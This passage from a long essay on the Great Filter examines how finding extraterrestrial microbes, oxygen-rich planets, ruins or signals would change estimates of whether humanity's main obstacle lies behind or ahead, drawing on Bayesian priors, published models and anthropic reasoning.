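Sandberg's summary describes a possible example. All known life uses nearly the same genetic system, which has changed very little over some 10⁴⁰ cell divisions. Biologists commonly think a simpler system preceded it, perhaps one based on RNA. If that earlier system was as stable as the present one, a switch away from it might happen less than once in 10¹⁰⁰ cell divisions. Most planets with life could then have only organisms that evolve too slowly to produce intelligence before their star makes the planet uninhabitable. On this view, s could be uncertain by a hundred orders of magnitude, about as much as in Verendel and Häggström's log-uniform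 prior.

The kind of microbe a probe found would therefore matter. An organism with its own version of genes, proteins and a code linking them would suggest that this transition is easy too, and leave less room for s. An organism that had never got beyond something like RNA would suggest only that the earliest steps are easy. It might also be mild evidence that life often gets stuck there, although a single case could not establish how often.

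Other ways of estimating s put it in a much narrower range. Sandberg mentions that one of Earth's roughly five billion species became technological, which would suggest a chance of at least 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per species. Counting whole assemblages of ten million species gives about one in 500. But as he notes, the selection effect may distort such counts, so neither figure is a reliable lower limit.

Biologists also disagree about the individual steps. Bostrom excluded photosynthesis from his candidates because he thought it had evolved several times, whereas Wilman and colleagues say its key machinery evolved only once, though very early. They also note that other researchers have questioned whether even the leading candidate, the evolution of complex cells, was unique or improbable.

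A warning in Hanson's 1998 paper applies to this whole way of arguing. He thought it tempting to place the filter in the least explored part of biology because the alternative is so unpleasant, and he compared this to the "God of the gaps", where people attribute miracles to whatever they don't understand. Sandberg and colleagues can reply that probability theory requires the estimate for the most uncertain factor to change most. That reply is sound if the ranges accurately reflect the uncertainty, but a wide range for biology and a narrow one for the future almost automatically place the filter in the past. They acknowledge part of this, saying that their conclusion would also change if the share of civilisations that become detectable turned out to be radically uncertain.

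Astronomers could measure part of s directly if life turned out to be common. Haqq-Misra and colleagues distinguish planets with a thin biosphere, like the early Earth, from those where life has transformed the atmosphere, as it did here when oxygen built up. If thin biospheres greatly outnumbered the others, there would be an improbable step between the origin of life and a complex biosphere, and we would already have passed it. If oxygen-rich planets were common and technology absent, the improbable step would probably be close to our own stage and could be just behind us or just ahead.

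Their own example shows that such a measurement would be weak. If all 60 planets in a survey had life and none showed signs of technology, the survey would show with 95 per cent confidence that at most 5 per cent of inhabited planets have detectable technology. That limit applies to s and part of q together, so it could not distinguish between civilisations that never arise and those that arise and then disappear. The survey would also miss planets like ours because, as Wilman and colleagues note, Earth's present technology would be hard to detect from another star.

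## When life elsewhere would be good news

If the priors for r, s and q are independent, learning that life begins easily affects the estimate of q only because another factor must then be small to explain why we see no other civilizations. One objection to Bostrom's argument assumes instead that if one step is easy, the others are more likely to be easy too. Microbes on Mars would then be a reason to raise our estimate of the chance of passing every step, including the ones ahead of us.

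### Three steps that rise and fall together

Verendel and Häggström built this assumption into their third prior. They suggest that most universes, real or hypothetical, might be either good at producing complexity in general or mostly sterile. They compare universes to cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. Some rules produce intricate patterns, while others soon leave the grid blank or repeating itself.

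In the extreme version, r, s and q all equal the same unknown number x, which has a log-uniform prior from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1. The expected number of visible civilisations is then Nx³, and the probability of seeing none is about e^(−Nx³). If N is 10²², that probability is tiny when x is much above N^(−1/3), or about 5 × 10⁻⁸. Finding microbes on one other planet multiplies the weight of each value of x by x, and finding a civilisation at our level multiplies it by x².

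Verendel and Häggström plotted the results as graphs. The linked column below is a new calculation from their model, set beside the earlier results for independent log-uniform priors:

| Evidence | Expected q, linked steps | Expected q, independent steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| The silence | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0042 |
| The silence and microbes on one planet | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0035 |
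| The silence and a human-level civilisation on one planet | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10⁻²² |

If the steps are linked, finding microbes raises the expected value of q about 120-fold. Given the silence alone, x could lie anywhere in the 93 orders of magnitude below the cap, with only a 1 per cent chance that it is above a tenth of the cap. Finding microbes raises that chance to 89 per cent. Finding a civilisation would be slightly better news still, which reverses Bostrom's ranking of discoveries.

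The size of the jump depends on the lowest value the prior includes. It would be 23-fold if that value were 10⁻²⁵ and about 1,300-fold if it were 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. But expected q ends up near 2 × 10⁻⁸ in both cases, because the discovery nearly rules out the very low values, however many the prior included.

The outlook is still terrible, since an expected q of 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ is about one chance in 43 million. Linked steps must be equally improbable, so each accounts for about seven of the filter's 22 orders of magnitude, and finding microbes cannot raise q much above 10⁻⁷ as long as we see no sign of other civilizations. For someone with independent priors, the same microbes would be bad news, but their expected q would still be about 150,000 times higher.

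### "A bit too extreme"

Verendel and Häggström themselves call the linked prior "a bit too extreme to make a very good choice". It assigns zero probability to a universe where, for example, life begins on half of all suitable planets but complex cells almost never evolve.

In an appendix they repair this by mixing two priors. A share ε of the credence goes to the independent uniform prior, which covers every combination of r, s and q, and the rest stays on the linked one. They prove that finding life still raises the expected value of q if ε is small enough. With N at 10²², ε doesn't have to be small. A new calculation with ε at one half gives practically the same 120-fold rise, because the silence had a probability of only about 10⁻¹⁹ under the uniform prior, so observing it moves nearly all the credence back to r = s = q. The appendix therefore proves that the reversal doesn't require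 ruling out other combinations of r, s and q, but it does little to make the linked prior more believable.

Mixing the linked prior with the independent log-uniform one gives a fairer test, since an empty sky is unsurprising under both. Given the silence, the chance that any particular planet has microbes is about one in five billion if the steps are perfectly linked, and about 0.4 per cent if they are independent. Finding microbes on the first planet searched would therefore be roughly 20 million times more likely if the steps are independent. Anyone who held the linked prior and then saw life on Mars would have good reason to drop that prior.

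Suppose someone starts out thinking the two priors equally likely. After the silence, their expected q is 0.0022, because the linked prior contributes almost nothing to it. Finding life then makes them nearly certain that the steps are not linked, which raises their expected q to 0.0035. If they had started with only a 10 per cent probability of linkage, the find would have lowered their expected q from 0.0039 to 0.0035. The find raises expected q only if the starting probability of linkage is above about 19 per cent.

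The find is good news for the first person because it shows that the steps can differ in difficulty, so the hard one could still be behind us. This is not the reason Verendel and Häggström had in mind, as the find doesn't show that every step is easy.

### It matters which steps are linked

A general rule covers all these cases. If every average is taken after accounting for the silence, then

E(q | find) − E(q) = Cov(r, q) / E(r).

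E is the expected value. Cov(r, q) is the covariance, which is positive if r and q tend to be large together and negative if one tends to be large when the other is small. Finding life is good news when the covariance is positive and bad news when it is negative. The silence lowers the covariance, because the product of r, s and q must be tiny. For the covariance to be positive, the link between r and q has to be strong enough to outweigh this effect.

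Links between only two of the steps have very different effects. The next calculation sets two of the three chances equal and leaves the third independent, again with log-uniform priors down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and N at 10²²:

| Linked steps | Expected q after the silence | Expected q after microbes too |
|---|---|---|
| r and s | 0.0039 | 1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| s and q | 0.0035 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| r and q | 0.0035 | 0.50 |

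If r and s are linked, finding microbes implies that the later biological steps are easy too, so q must account for most of the filter. If s and q are linked and r is large, s and q must each account for half of the 22 orders of magnitude, so neither can be much above 10⁻¹¹. Finding microbes is good news only if r and q are linked. It then suggests that civilisations like ours usually succeed, and the filter becomes the evolution of intelligence, which we have already got through.

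The link between r and s is by far the easiest to defend. Both depend on chemistry, liquid water and a planet that stays habitable for a long time. If the universe's chemistry readily produces cells, it might well readily produce complex cells too.

A link between r and q is harder to think of. Whether molecules in a pond start copying themselves seems to have little to do with whether a civilisation survives its own weapons or can build a ship that reaches another star. One possible link is dangerous radiation from space, which could sterilise young planets and destroy civilisations.

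Sandberg looked for connections of this kind in *The Drake equation and correlations*. One candidate is the galaxy's structure, if only some regions suit Earth-like planets. Another is gamma-ray bursts, which may have held back complex life everywhere until they became less frequent. Panspermia could also make life, and therefore intelligence, more common in some regions. Sandberg simulated 10,000 possible sites for life, with civilisations a hundred times as likely inside regions that panspermia had reached. Scattering the same number of civilisations at random could more than double the typical distance to the nearest neighbour. That difference matters for planning a search, but it is negligible compared with a filter of 22 orders of magnitude.

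He found no natural cause of massive correlations and guessed that a strong one would be artificial, caused for example by a civilisation that seeds planets with life or wipes out its competitors. If someone had seeded Mars, microbes there would be direct evidence that a civilisation can spread through space, though we would have to explain why we see no other trace of it.

Sandberg's survey concerns differences between places within one universe, whereas Verendel and Häggström link r and q through our uncertainty about the universe as a whole. Even if every galaxy were identical, someone who didn't know how favourable the laws of nature are to complexity could reasonably treat r and q as positively correlated. The survey has little bearing on that possibility. But the only support for such a correlation so far is an analogy with cellular automata, which is weak for q in particular because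 a rule can produce intricate patterns without producing any that take over the whole grid.

### When an empty galaxy is no surprise

Sandberg and colleagues offer another reason for calm, without linking the steps. They are so uncertain about the origin of life that the silence hardly needs explaining. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) illustrates their reasoning with a coin toss, where heads gives ten billion alien civilisations and tails gives none. The average is five billion, but an empty sky only means that the coin landed tails, which happens half the time.

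In their model, "tails" is a universe where life almost never begins. They estimate that the number of times life begins per suitable planet is uncertain by at least 200 orders of magnitude. About 20 of these come from not knowing how much of a planet could host the right chemistry, which might need a whole ocean or only a thin film on warm rock.

Most of the rest comes from the reaction rate, for which they draw on a thought experiment about proteins. A moderate-sized protein would take far more than 10²⁰⁰ times the present age of the universe to find its folded shape by random search. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has shaped them to. Before evolution, some other process would have had to guide the chemistry, and nobody knows whether one existed or how well it worked.

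Häggström defended a similarly wide range in *The New York Times claim about extraterrestrials was pulled out of thin air* (2016). The astrophysicist Adam Frank had written that doubting that another advanced civilisation had ever existed required a pessimism that "borders on the irrational". Häggström replied that Frank had no evidence for the assumption behind this, and that for all anyone knows, the chance that a suitable planet produces a civilisation like ours could be 0.9 or 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

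These are the probabilities of being alone that Sandberg and colleagues published, before and after several versions of the silence:

| Evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at 1,000 stars examined | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilisation in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
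| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The first row shows why they say the paradox dissolves. Even before taking into account that searches have found no one, the chance that we are the only civilisation in the galaxy is better than even, although the mean estimate is 27 million civilisations per galaxy.

Nearly all of this comes from the origin of life. Setting every other factor to the most optimistic estimate in the literature still left the chances in the first row at 41 and 32 per cent. Raising the typical rate of life's origin by ten orders of magnitude also had little effect, because the low tail of its distribution extends much further than that.

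An independent origin of life on Mars would cut off this tail. In a new calculation from their published ranges, knowing that life begins easily lowers the chance that we are alone in the galaxy, before considering the silence, from 52 to about 10 per cent. The chance that we are alone in the observable universe drops from 38 per cent to practically zero. We would still see nobody, despite these lower chances of being alone.

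The silence would then be hard to explain. With the middle value of each remaining factor, about 30 million detectable civilisations would have arisen in the Milky Way over ten billion years. Even with every factor at the bottom of its range, there would have been about 1,000. If 30 million arose and none settled the galaxy, the chance that a given civilisation would settle it is probably below one in ten million.

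The paper's main text does not analyze the discovery of microbes, but a supplement covers a similar case, a hidden second biosphere on Earth.

How alarming a find would be depends on the narrow range they assumed for the evolution of intelligence. They also ran a version in which intelligence is as uncertain as the origin of life. In that version, a find would leave about a 38 per cent chance, before taking the silence into account, that we are alone in the observable universe. We could then explain the silence again, and it would mainly be evidence that intelligence rarely evolves, rather than that our future is in danger.

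Sandberg and colleagues also draw no conclusion from our own existence. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* starts from nearly the same prior but applies the self-indication assumption. This makes it likely that life is fairly common even without evidence from Mars, so finding life there would change much less.

### What someone has to believe

The news is bad only for someone who thinks that the origin of life has little direct connection with the fate of civilisations, and that the steps between the two can't account for the whole filter. They might think the steps can't do so because they believe that biology limits how improbable complex cells and intelligence can be, or that whatever makes life begin easily also makes it develop easily. The latter reason gives the worst results, with expected q falling from 0.0039 to 10⁻¹³ in the example above.

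The news is close to neutral for someone who thinks the later biological steps could be almost arbitrarily improbable and are unrelated to the first. It would also be neutral for someone who already knew q from other evidence. If engineers and historians could establish that half of all civilisations like ours go on to spread through space, we would learn from microbes on Mars only that the filter lay in s.

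Finding life elsewhere would be good news only if some cause favours both the origin of life and the survival of civilisations, or if we already suspected fairly strongly that every step is equally improbable and the find refuted that. Neither condition is absurd, but nobody has described a convincing mechanism for the first. The second requires a credence of at least 19 per cent that steps as different as chemistry and politics have exactly the same odds, which seems high.

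The bad-news interpretation is therefore the most plausible of the three, but its strength depends on how improbable the later biological steps could be, and we would not learn that from a Martian microbe.

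## How much each kind of discovery would shift the filter

A radio message would rule out many more candidate steps than a fossil bacterium would. The table compares nine discoveries for the person in the earlier example, who thinks a single step is the filter. That person assigns a probability of 40 per cent to the origin of life, 20 to complex cells, 10 to animals, 20 to human-level intelligence and technology, and 10 to a step ahead of us. Each discovery rules out some steps, and the remaining probabilities scale up to total 100 per cent.

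| Discovery | Candidate steps it clears | Main doubt | Credence that the filter is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | – | 10% |
| Fossil microbes on Mars | Origin of life | Whether they are fossils, and whether they are related to us | 16.7% |
| Living microbes in Europa or Enceladus | Origin of life | Whether they are related to us, which biologists could test | 16.7% |
| A biosignature gas on one exoplanet | Origin of life | Whether life made the gas | 16.7% |
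| Oxygen-rich atmospheres on many exoplanets | Origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis | Whether life made the oxygen | 20% |
| Complex cells | Origin of life, complex cells | Whether a fossil cell was really complex | 25% |
| Animal fossils | Origin of life, complex cells, animals | Whether their microbial ancestors were related to ours | 33% |
| Ruins of a dead civilisation | Every step up to our stage | Whether the objects are artificial | Near 100% |
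| A living civilisation's signal | Every step up to our stage | Whether the signal is artificial | Near 100% |
| A civilisation spread over many stars | All of them, if such civilisations are common | Whether the effect is natural | 10% if it is the only one, near zero if there are many |

The last column assumes that the find is real and that the life had a separate origin. For oxygen, it also assumes that half of the 20 points for complex cells belong to an earlier step, the evolution of oxygen-producing photosynthesis.

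### Three ways to find microbes

The three microbe finds have the same figure in the table, but we could not be equally sure of them. Let p be the probability that a find is both real and independent of Earth life. If it is a false alarm or a relative of ours, the credence stays at about 10 per cent, so

P(ahead) = 10% + p × (16.7% − 10%).

Suppose scientists think there is a 60 per cent chance that some Martian structures are fossils, and a 50 per cent chance that any life there had a separate origin. Then p is 30 per cent, and the credence rises from 10 to 12 per cent. If a second find had the same p, and the doubts about it were unrelated to those about the first, the chance that at least one is genuine would rise to 51 per cent, and the credence to 13.4 per cent.

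Present claims would barely change the credence. If there is between a one in seven and a one in four chance that Cheyava Falls records life, and an even chance that any such life arose independently, the credence would be between 10.5 and 10.8 per cent. A 3 per cent chance of life on K2-18b would make it 10.2 per cent.

Living cells from Europa or Enceladus would leave much less doubt. If their genetic molecule were unlike ours and p reached 95 per cent, the credence would be 16.3 per cent. If the discovery were a gas on an exoplanet, nearly all the doubt would be about whether life made it.

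### Oxygen, complex cells and animals

A planet with plenty of oxygen would tell us more than one with only a trace of some biological gas. Watson (2025) argues in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* that oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, one that would take longer on average than a planet stays habitable. Cyanobacteria are the only simple cells that can do it, and they do so by coupling two light-capturing systems and using a unique catalyst to split water. Plants and algae acquired the ability by taking in cyanobacteria or their descendants.

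Oxygen can also build up without life, for instance when a planet loses its hydrogen to space, so Watson recommends looking for methane alongside it. The two gases destroy each other, so something has to keep replenishing both, and on Earth that is mainly life. The Galileo spacecraft detected this combination when it observed Earth. Finding both gases on many planets would also reduce the risk of being misled by one unusual planet, but not the risk that a common chemical process nobody has thought of produces them without life.

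Oxygen would not show that complex cells had evolved. Earth had cyanobacteria long before it had cells with a nucleus, and a telescope could not reliably tell the two stages apart. Evidence of complex cells would probably have to come from a sample, and even fossils might not settle the question. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) note in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* that palaeontologists cannot confidently classify many of Earth's fossils from the middle Proterozoic. Some might be organisms that arose from separate mergers of simple cells and only resembled our ancestors. A similar fossil from Mars would be at least as hard to interpret.

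Animal fossils would be far easier to recognise. If a Martian trilobite shared microbial ancestors with us, it would rule out complex cells and animals as the filter, but not the origin of life. The credence that the filter lies ahead of us would then be 10/70, or 14.3 per cent, so a related trilobite would be slightly better news than an unrelated bacterium. If there were a 40 per cent chance that the trilobite had a separate origin, the credence would be 0.4 × 33.3 + 0.6 × 14.3, or about 22 per cent.

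### Ruins and signals

Civilisations leave remains, and extinct civilisations could greatly outnumber those that still exist. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, considers an optimistic case in which one technological species arises in the galaxy every year. If each lasts 1,000 years, about 1,000 exist now, but some ten billion have existed in total. A radio search could find only those that exist now, but the Moon and the planets might have collected traces of extinct ones too, over 4.5 billion years.

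Those traces could also come from civilisations that never visited. Asteroid mining and abandoned structures would produce clouds of debris, and starlight would push specks about a thousandth of a millimetre wide into interstellar space. Even a civilisation that wanted to hide might be unable to stop them from escaping. Crawford suggests searching lunar and planetary soil for such specks of unusual alloys. Researchers would have to rule out every natural source of the alloy, including processes nobody has considered, as they would with biosignatures.

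A confirmed speck of alien technology would show that another civilisation had reached about our stage and probably gone a little further. A whole probe in the solar system would also show that a civilisation can cross interstellar space, which would rule out one possible obstacle ahead of us.

Finding ruins and finding a signal would have similar implications for our prospects of spreading through space, although ruins feel like worse news because their makers are dead. The silence already implies that if civilisations like ours are common, nearly all of them fail to expand, so one known failure adds almost no new evidence.

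The figure stays near 100 per cent even though a single signal would come from a search of many stars. If the signal implied that an average galaxy produces at least one civilisation at our stage, there would have been about 10¹¹ in the observable universe. If they had enough time to expand and none visibly did, the chance that a given civilisation expands is probably below 3 × 10⁻¹¹. Up to 11 of the filter's 22 orders of magnitude could still be behind us, but the other 11 would be ahead.

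A real signal would matter so much that even a doubtful one would shift the credence. A signal with a 1 per cent chance of being artificial would raise it from 10 to 10.9 per cent, as much as a microbe find with a 13 or 14 per cent chance of being real and independent.

A signal would be a poor guide to how long civilisations usually last. In *The Eschatian Hypothesis*, Kipping (2025) argues that the first civilisation astronomers detect will probably be unusually "loud", and perhaps unstable or dying. In astronomy, the objects that are easiest to detect are often unusual. About a third of the stars visible to the naked eye are giants, although less than 1 per cent of all stars are. Seven of the 22 exoplanets confirmed before 2000 were giant planets very close to their stars, but fewer than 1 per cent of Sun-like stars have such a planet.

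Kipping supports this with a simple model. The distance at which a telescope can detect a source grows as the square root of its luminosity L, so the volume of space it can search grows as L^(3/2). If η is the share of all civilisation-time spent in a loud phase, the ratio of loud to quiet detections is about

η × (L_loud / L_quiet)^(3/2).

If η is one in a million, most detections will be of loud civilisations when these are more than 10,000 times as luminous as quiet ones. In the same model, if a civilisation that goes loud releases a tenth of its lifetime energy in a millionth of its lifetime, we would detect as many loud civilisations as quiet ones even if only about 3 per cent of civilisations ever went loud. Detecting one apparent nuclear war would therefore be weak evidence that most civilisations end in nuclear war.

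For steady signals, the bias is in the opposite direction. If 999 of every 1,000 civilisations transmitted for 100 years and the other transmitted for a million, about 91 per cent of those transmitting at any moment would be long-lived. A listener who assumed the first signal came from a typical civilisation would be far too optimistic about how long civilisations last.

### What a joint survey of life and technology would mean

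Astronomers could avoid relying on one odd case by looking for both life and technology on the same large set of planets. Haqq-Misra and colleagues imagine one telescope that finds inhabited planets and a second mission that checks them for signs of technology, such as artificial greenhouse gases or waste heat. They count only planets whose technology is global, energy-intensive and detectable by telescope, a stage Earth is still approaching.

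If planets with technology were common, Haqq-Misra and colleagues would put the filter in our past or conclude that there was none, because many others would have got through our current stage, with its energy and climate problems, and built something lasting. If life were common but technology absent, they would suspect a filter close to our own stage.

The number of planets needed depends on both shares. If η_life is the share of planets with life and η_tech the share of those with detectable technology, it is

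N = log(1 − c) / [η_life × log(1 − η_tech)],

where c is the level of confidence. They estimate that about 50 planets would be enough to establish that life and technology are both common, and about 100 to establish that life is common and technology rare. If life is rare, the survey would need about 300 planets when technology is common among them, and about 3,000 when it is not.

They conclude too much from one of their examples, in which a survey of 60 planets finds neither life nor technology. They infer that at most 64 per cent of inhabited planets have detectable technology, which assumes that three of the 60 planets, or 5 per cent, were inhabited. But 5 per cent is only the upper limit on the share of planets that are inhabited, given that the survey found no life. If none was inhabited, the survey gives no information about how often life develops technology.

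Wilman and colleagues treat finding common life without technology as evidence of a filter ahead, although a survey with that result couldn't show whether civilisations had never arisen or had disappeared. It could also miss short-lived civilisations. If every inhabited planet had a civilisation for 1,000 years out of a billion, a survey of 60 planets would almost certainly find none.

Some explanations don't involve a filter. Haqq-Misra and colleagues mention that conditions in the galaxy may only recently have allowed technology to develop, and that advanced civilisations may be unrecognisable to us. Crawford adds that a planet like Earth could support perhaps dozens of separate transitions to technology over a billion years or more. Finding many rich biospheres with no technology might therefore hint that civilisations are hiding, but it might equally mean that the transition almost never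 happens.

### Why Hanson thinks a signal is bad news

Hanson (2021) argues in *Seeing ANYTHING Other Than Huge-Civ Is Bad News* that finding an advanced civilisation that has not expanded would be a bad sign. Because no civilisation has become big and visible across space, the total filter would stay the same size, and the discovery would only move more of it to the stages above that civilisation, all of which are ahead of us. He was responding to an article which suggested that UFOs would be a hopeful sign if they were alien probes, since at least one civilisation would have got far beyond us. Hanson also thought that any aliens here would probably be here to stop us from expanding.

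Haqq-Misra and colleagues define success differently from Hanson. They count a civilisation that lives sustainably around one star for a billion years as a success, whereas he counts it as a failure because it has not spread.

The earlier credences show how much these measures can differ. Suppose astronomers have established that life begins easily, which puts the probability of a filter ahead at 16.7 per cent. If we split that equally between a filter that destroys civilisations before they build a lasting technology and one that only prevents lasting civilisations from expanding, each has a probability of 8.3 per cent.

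If a thorough survey then finds lasting technology on many planets, the first possibility drops to zero and the second rises to nearly 100 per cent. Our chance of surviving then looks excellent, but our chance of spreading looks hopeless. If the survey finds none, and would have detected it, the second possibility drops to zero and the first rises slightly, to 9.1 per cent. The total credence in a filter ahead falls from 16.7 to 9.1 per cent, which would be good news by Hanson's measure. It would be slightly bad news by the other measure, because the first possibility has become more likely.

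Anyone who cares mainly about avoiding human extinction should therefore welcome the discovery of a galaxy full of quiet, long-lived civilisations. Such civilisations might also stay quiet for undramatic reasons. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) considers modest limits to technology, which could make both detectable engineering and the wish to explore less common. These limits should discourage anyone who hopes that humanity will settle other galaxies, but they would not themselves cause extinction.

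Hanson's ranking needs a criterion for when another civilisation has reached our stage. The astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver objected that evolution has no such stages. Human-like intelligence belongs to one species, and he saw no more reason to expect it elsewhere than to expect a particular change in English pronunciation. Hanson replied in 2022 that the stage could be defined by mastery of nuclear power and spaceflight, since almost any civilisation that later expanded would have passed through it. This definition seems good enough for reading the table. Lineweaver's objection still bears on how probable the step to human-like intelligence is, and if he is right, much of the filter could lie at that step.

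In the same reply, Hanson estimated that Earth had at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing a big, visible civilisation within ten million years. A signal implying one civilisation like ours per galaxy would be hard to reconcile with that estimate, because the limit of 3 × 10⁻¹¹ calculated above is about 30,000 times lower.

The only discovery Hanson could imagine as good news was a big, visible civilisation, perhaps one whose signs astronomers had misread as natural. How good the news would be depends on how many such civilisations there are. A microbe on the first planet searched is one success in one trial, while a single expanding civilisation in the observable universe is one success in about 10²² trials. If there were only one, the filter would still be enormous, and we would not know where it lay.

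A new calculation with Verendel and Häggström's model supports this. With their uniform prior, seeing exactly one such civilisation raises the expected value of q only from 0.038, its value after the silence, to 0.039. With the log-uniform prior, the expected value rises from 0.0042 to 0.038, because the sighting excludes the very low values of q that the silence alone allows.

Hanson also regarded a deeper search that still finds no visible civilisation as bad news, since it is evidence of a larger total filter. With the uniform prior, though, a tenfold increase in the number of planets known to have produced no such civilisation lowers the expected value of q by only about 4 per cent. A lifeless Mars would still be mildly good news, because it would be evidence that r in particular is small.

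### Evidence from Earth

Evidence from Earth alone can shift the filter if an evolutionary step happened here twice. Our existence didn't require the second occurrence, so the selection effect largely doesn't apply to it. Intelligence in birds and mammals is an imperfect example, because both groups may have inherited the crucial step from a shared ancestor.

Octopuses are a better example of intelligence evolving independently. They use tools and solve problems, yet Mills and colleagues point out that their last common ancestor with mammals was presumably a tiny marine worm with little intelligence. Suppose that half of the 20 points for human-level intelligence and technology belong to the evolution of clever animals, and the other half to the step from clever animals to technology. If octopuses rule out the first step as the filter but not the second, the credence in a filter ahead rises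 from 10 to 11.1 per cent.

An earlier industrial species on Earth would also clear the remaining half. Mills and colleagues note that palaeontologists have hardly considered the possibility, and that after tens or hundreds of millions of years the species' traces might have vanished or look natural. There is no evidence that one existed. Finding some would raise the credence only to 12.5 per cent, compared with nearly 100 per cent for ruins on another planet, because the earlier species would share our origin of life, complex cells and animal ancestry.

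Laboratory work could show that the origin of life is not the filter. In 2008 Bostrom noted that experiments with water and gases like those of the early Earth had produced little more than a few simple amino acids. Such failures are weak evidence that life rarely begins, because a process could easily fail in every laboratory flask and still succeed on nearly every suitable planet. If Earth's oceans, which hold about 10²¹ litres, had 100 million years to produce the first cell, they had 10²⁹ litre-years in total. A thousand one-litre flasks running for a century would have only 10⁵.

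A success would count for much more. If a flask of plausible early-Earth chemicals produced living cells without intervention, the origin of life could hardly be the filter, and the credence would rise to 16.7 per cent, as it would for microbes on Mars. But chemists usually purify their ingredients and choose the order in which they combine them. Making a cell that way would show that chemistry can produce life, but not how often this happens in nature.

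### Were the later steps improbable at all?

The table gives half of the original credence to complex cells, animals and intelligence. The main reason to think these steps are improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues argue that this is weak evidence, for three reasons.

Some evolutionary steps that seem to have happened only once may have also happened in lineages that died out without a trace. Plants and algae owe their photosynthesis to an ancient cell that took in a cyanobacterium, which biologists long thought was a unique event. They then found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar between 90 and 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about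 it.

A successful lineage can also prevent similar ones from arising by occupying the available living space or destroying the conditions in which it arose. Photosynthesis, for example, filled the air with oxygen, which would make a new origin of life very difficult.

*Paulinella* is good evidence that an apparently unique event can recur, but it doesn't show that complex cells evolve easily, because it was already a complex cell when it acquired its photosynthetic partner. Watson mentions that the critical innovation in complex cells may have been the ability to engulf other cells. If so, mergers could be common after that innovation even if the innovation itself is extremely rare.

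In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence must usually take far longer to evolve than a star like the Sun lasts, because otherwise we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. Mills and colleagues argue instead that humans appeared so late because the younger Earth could not have supported us. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of the present oxygen level to live long-term, and open fires need about 88 per cent. The air has reliably held that much only for about the last 400 million years, or 9 per cent of Earth's history.

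This explains why no industrial species appeared two billion years ago, but not most of the wait since oxygen reached modern levels, so Watson still counts the traits that set humans apart as an unlikely step. Mills and colleagues suggest that other human-like species might have evolved if ours had not taken over the niche, but that would explain only the most recent part of the wait.

Watson accepts that the environment caused long delays and builds them into the model. If n hard steps have to fit into a habitable period t_h, and delays between them add up to Δ, the last step happens on average at time

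(n × t_h + Δ) / (n + 1).

Humans appeared about 80 per cent of the way through a habitable period of roughly 5.7 billion years. Without delays, the best fit to this timing is four hard steps. With 1.5 billion years of delays, the best fit falls to between two and three, including the emergence of humans. Even with these delays, the timing doesn't rule out hard steps.

Mills and colleagues present their view as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and do not claim to have refuted it. They say that the Great Filter depends on that model, which is only partly right. The filter is inferred from the silence, which is harder to explain if the biological steps were easy. They answer that searches for signals have covered too little to make the silence puzzling. That is a fair point about radio, but a weaker one about civilisations that would have rebuilt whole galaxies.

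Suppose their argument persuades someone to halve the credence that the filter lies at each later biological step. Before any discovery, the credence in a filter ahead rises from 10 to 13.3 per cent. Finding microbes on Mars would raise it to 28.6 per cent instead of 16.7, complex cells to 40 instead of 25, and animals to 50 instead of 33. Someone who ruled out those later steps would start at 20 per cent, and finding a single microbe of independent origin would raise that to 100.

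Mills and colleagues acknowledge that even if life evolves readily, oxygen might rarely build up on planets whose mass, composition or interior differs from Earth's. Someone who moved the credence lost by biological explanations to geological ones would keep the original 10 per cent, and the original 16.7 per cent after finding microbes, because the improbable step would still be behind us.

Searching for oxygen on other planets would test these views against each other. Watson predicts that telescopes may find atmospheres like that of the early Earth but almost certainly none rich in oxygen from life. Mills and colleagues expect oxygen to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. If they are right, the discovery would rule out photosynthesis as the filter and also make the remaining biological steps look easier. If we halve the original credence that the filter is one of those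 remaining steps, finding oxygen-rich atmospheres would raise the credence in a filter ahead to 33 per cent, instead of the 20 per cent in the table.

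## How reasoning about one's own existence changes the update

The updates so far assume, as Bostrom does, that humanity's existence is no evidence about r or s. Some philosophers think it is very strong evidence that life and intelligence arise easily. If they are right, the silence should already have made us almost certain that the filter is ahead, and finding microbes on Mars would hardly change our minds.

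### Ten people or a thousand

*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, by Mark Xu, uses a thought experiment from the philosophers John Leslie and Nick Bostrom. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, and if it lands tails, a thousand, each alone in a numbered room. You wake up in one of the rooms and know all this. The two sides disagree about how likely it is that the coin landed tails.

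Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you keep the ordinary odds for the coin and treat yourself as a random member of whichever group exists. Somebody would have woken up either way, so the chance of tails is still 50 per cent. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you reason as if you were a random member of all the people who might have existed. A thousand of the 1,010 possible people wake up after tails, so the chance of tails is 99 per cent.

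Suppose you then open the door and see that your room is number 7. Someone in a group of ten was certain to be in one of the first ten rooms, while someone in a group of a thousand had a 1 per cent chance.

| What you know | Chance of tails on SSA | Chance of tails on SIA |
|---|---|---|
| That you exist | 50% | 99% |
| That you are in one of the first ten rooms | 1% | 50% |

The second row is a small version of the doomsday argument. If humanity will have trillions of members, we are surprisingly early among them, so on SSA we should expect fewer people to come. SIA cancels this effect, which is one of the main arguments for it. SIA also doesn't require choosing a reference class, the group from which you imagine yourself drawn. On SSA, the answer can depend on whether that group includes only humans, all intelligent beings, or our distant descendants.

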